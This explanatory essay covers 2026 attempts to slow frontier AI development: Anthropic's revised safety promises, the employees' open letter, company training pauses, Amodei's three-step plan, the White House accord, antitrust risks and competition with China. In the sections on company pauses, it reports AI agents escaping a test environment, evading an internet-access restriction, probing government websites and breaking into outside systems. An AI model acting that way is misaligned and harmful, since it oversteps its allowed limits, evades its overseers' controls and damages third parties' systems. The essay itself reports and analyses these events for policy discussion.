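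On November 10 Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or when it expected them. Its promise to delay applies once it has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise is now in force.

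METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts about future models. Anthropic says it intended the redactions to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry for a company with competitors, but it means that competition leads companies to withhold the evidence they would need to trust one another.

Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, it promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance. It must also get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. A separate annual audit covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it should have delayed.

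### What a company loses by revising its promise

Anthropic can change its policy without anyone else's permission. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

In 2024, Anthropic disclosed several lapses from its first year under its safety policy. It had finished one round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one encouraged rushed testing. The explanation is sensible and the lapse was trivial, but Anthropic itself discovered the breach, judged how serious it was and rewrote the rule.

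California law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with that law, and Calvin called this framework weaker than the company's main policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that the company has one document for the law and another "for real". If he is right, Anthropic can withdraw a promise from its main policy without breaking the law.

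Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for dropping its old promise. Nine months later, in November 2026, it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. Investors may even have preferred a company that had kept the right to continue, since a long pause could have cost them a lot of money.

The damage to its credibility with rivals could matter more. A company that has seen a competitor rewrite one promise will probably expect it to rewrite the next one under pressure. In the example of two evenly matched companies, this expectation lowers q, and once q falls below one half, each company does better by going ahead.

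## Attempts in 2026 to agree on a slower pace of AI development

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help make it possible for the whole industry to slow down. The signers came from nearly a dozen companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and start-ups such as Thinking Machines among them. A day later the number of signers had passed 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

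The signers worried most about AI that does AI research. They wrote that capabilities might improve faster than anyone could understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their request that the government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed for a deliberate slowdown. Those tools would presumably include ways for one company to check that another had stopped training. The letter did not call for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers disagreed among themselves.

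Amodei and three of Anthropic's other co-founders signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. OpenAI endorsed it as a company. In a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help the government and other companies work out how.

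Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Tools for checking on rivals would not help in such a game, but they might be nearly all the companies need if most would rather slow down together than race.

### What the signers could promise

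Most of the biologists who signed the 1974 letter ran laboratories, so they could begin the moratorium by stopping their own experiments. Most signers of the July letter could only ask others to act, since an engineer at Google, for example, can't stop Google from training its next model. The July letter neither committed its signers to refuse any work nor named a kind of work that should stop.

A few had more power than that. Amodei could have proposed a delay at Anthropic the same day, and Pachocki and Chen presumably had much influence over what OpenAI trained. They signed the same request as everyone else, which suggests that even the people in charge thought it too risky to slow down without their rivals.

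Nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the launch-day list, shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. An anonymous signature adds to the total, but colleagues can't hold the signer to it. In 1974, by contrast, Roy Curtiss sent hundreds of biologists a signed pledge to stop his own experiments.

AI researchers might have found it easier to agree on what should trigger a pause than on how fast the field should move. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts. Ninety-three per cent agreed that a company should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample was small, and the experts could agree with this statement without agreeing on what counted as "sufficiently" dangerous.

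### The pauses companies made alone

OpenAI had already stopped some work when the letter appeared. A week before the letter, it had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. According to Axios, Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The two-week pause covered work to prepare the latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had also held back its largest planned run until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting that run.

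OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run had got around a restriction on internet access, and that OpenAI had stopped the run. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models in which they could operate other software. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

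Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, the company said it had halted cybersecurity tests that involved outside systems. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

The incidents gave both companies selfish reasons to pause, because another attack could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. The pauses also protected the public, but they covered only particular kinds of training and testing, and each company could continue other work.

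Anthropic's later delay is better evidence of restraint because it did not follow an incident. On November 30, Amodei said the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

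Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time. Six weeks is also shorter than the gap between the leading American companies, which he estimated can be a few months. A company near the front can delay that long without falling far behind, so the delay is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a year's delay.

### Amodei's three steps

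On September 12, Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the whole industry. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of more capable AI since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

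Amodei wanted training to continue, but with capabilities improving slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. In 2026, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

In his first step, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for a similar purpose. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

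Anthropic committed only to the first step, and had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could solve part of the secrecy problem that has weakened promises between competing companies. A rival has more reason to wait if independent evaluators can confirm that Anthropic is waiting too. However, the evaluators would need permission to tell the rival, and METR had already found that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some of what it had seen.

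### Who agreed, and who promised anything

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their leaders committed to much less than those endorsements suggest.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

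The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but mentions no commitment from Hassabis. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied three days after the essay appeared that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

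Anthropic and OpenAI both made a new promise to give evaluators access, but none of the five men promised that day to delay a model.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, because a slowdown helps preserve its lead. This gives Anthropic's competitors a reason to distrust Amodei's warning, even if it is sincere.

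### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of supervision:

- controls to monitor what models can do and to stop them breaking into computer systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
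- an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently
- a committee of independent directors to oversee all of this and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal obligations. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company can choose its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not specify a common testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signers as saying only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

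None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. This probably explains why Zuckerberg could call the accord "a significant positive step" two weeks after doubting the need for a general slowdown. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that a pause would have to control, also signed, but the accord concerns how companies supervise their own models and does not commit Nvidia to refusing any sales.

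Officials met representatives of the six companies on December 3 to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31. The companies are also to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Two months after the signing, the main result was a timetable with dates that outsiders can check, which the accord lacked.

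### Why an agreement to slow down might be illegal

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to produce less is a standard example, because customers then pay more or get a worse product. The four bakeries that agreed to close on Sundays could have had a legal problem as well as a practical one. AI companies sell access to their models, so a court might treat an agreement to delay better models as an agreement to limit output.

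Safety is not an automatic defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would make a fairly similar argument.

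Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains how lawyers think competition law limits cooperation on AI safety. Companies can probably share technical information about threats, model flaws, incidents and defenses, and they can test models together. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law, took a similar view of sharing cybersecurity information in 2014. Each company can also slow down by itself. The legal risk grows when rivals discuss release dates, spending on training or the speed of development, because companies normally compete on these.

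In September, specialists were already warning that a collective slowdown might be unlawful, according to *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026). AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

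Other officials and lawyers have said that safety cooperation needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who ran the Justice Department's competition work, offered to meet any company with a concern. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. They are probably right about sharing test results and warnings. But Amodei's second step also includes limits on the rate of progress, and general approval of safety cooperation would not settle whether those limits are legal.

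No authority is known to have assured the companies by early December that they could slow down together. The Justice Department was considering guidance in September, and it has a procedure for telling companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission were also revising their general advice on cooperation between competitors, which dates from 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November the Chamber was still asking lawyers, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. The Justice Department did publish guidance on AI on December 3, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) says it concerns how prosecutors judge companies' internal compliance programs.

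Even a favorable statement would only partly protect the companies, because private plaintiffs and state governments can also sue under competition law. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit had already accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter article written by ChatGPT, dates the suit to September 18 and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company as defendants. The article suggests that the plaintiff will struggle to show that such a recent agreement, if there was one, has already harmed customers. That seems plausible, since the companies had publicly agreed only that they ought to slow down.

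Competition law may also help explain why the companies' safety policies are so vague about rivals. A promise to pause for six months if two named competitors did the same would look more like an offer to form an illegal agreement. The July letter carried less legal risk, because American law generally protects people who jointly ask the government to act, even when they want it to limit competition.

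State lawmakers have urged the companies to cooperate. In a September 4 letter, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). They could not promise that federal officials or private plaintiffs would see such coordination the same way.

### From agreement to legislation

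A law that slowed every company would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would not need to reach an agreement with one another. Amodei outlined such a law in his second essay, on November 30. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports that one limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

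The wait is meant to interrupt the cycle in which each model speeds up work on its successor. If a company takes 120 days to develop a model and immediately uses it to build the next, it produces three generations in 360 days. A 60-day wait would stretch each cycle to 180 days and allow only two. The real effect would be smaller, because employees could keep working with the older model during the wait.

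Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal the same day. They wanted shared limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, with each company proving that its safeguards work before it crosses the next threshold. A company that could prove this would be free to move quickly, whereas Amodei's wait would apply even to a company with excellent safeguards. But someone would have to measure intelligence far above the human level and judge the proof, which is much harder than checking that 60 days have passed.

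David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for themselves. The objection is stronger against audits of every model than against a waiting period for the few companies at the frontier. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had not passed any of these measures.

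### The parties to a slowdown now

Any slowdown would clearly need Anthropic and OpenAI. Alberto thinks Google, Meta and xAI will struggle to catch up with them. If so, the two leaders could slow frontier development by themselves, but only while their lead lasted. Google in particular has its own chips and enormous revenue to help it catch up. A longer slowdown would need all five companies. Microsoft did not sign the accord, although the head of its AI business, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

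Investors don't have to approve a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19 and announced its six-week delay 11 days later. Investors would have more say over a pause of a year or more, because a frontier company needs outside money for chips and many of its employees hold shares. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the profit motive and the companies' planned stock offerings among the obstacles to slowing down. It also reports that OpenAI had put off its offering for the year while it worked on safety, so investors' demands do not always prevail.

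The US government could defeat a voluntary slowdown by suing the companies that joined it, or by paying another company to continue. It could also make a slowdown compulsory. Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may prevent misunderstandings but does not limit what either country builds.

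Unless Chinese developers take part, a slowdown can delay AI development by no more than the American lead, whether American companies stop or only slow down. Suppose Chinese companies are nine months behind and continue at full speed while American companies drop to half speed. The Chinese companies gain half a month every month, so they catch up after 18 months. In that time the American companies have done nine months' worth of work, so they are nine months behind where they would have been at full speed. If the American companies dropped to a quarter of full speed instead, the Chinese companies would catch up after 12 months, and the delay would again be nine months.

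If the American companies lead by L months and work at a fraction s of full speed, they lose their lead after L/(1 − s) months. By then they have delayed their progress by L months, whatever speed they chose. Amodei estimates that Chinese models usually trail by six to 12 months at most. He hopes to gain a year or two, so his plan needs either China's cooperation or some way of slowing China down.

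The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because Chinese companies learn from American models and might slow down if there were fewer new ones to learn from. Amodei also wants to slow them deliberately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and preventing its companies from stealing models or training their own on the answers of American ones.

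The *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI with "technological barriers" and preserve American dominance. Restrictions that could give American companies time to slow down without China may therefore make it harder to persuade China to slow down too.
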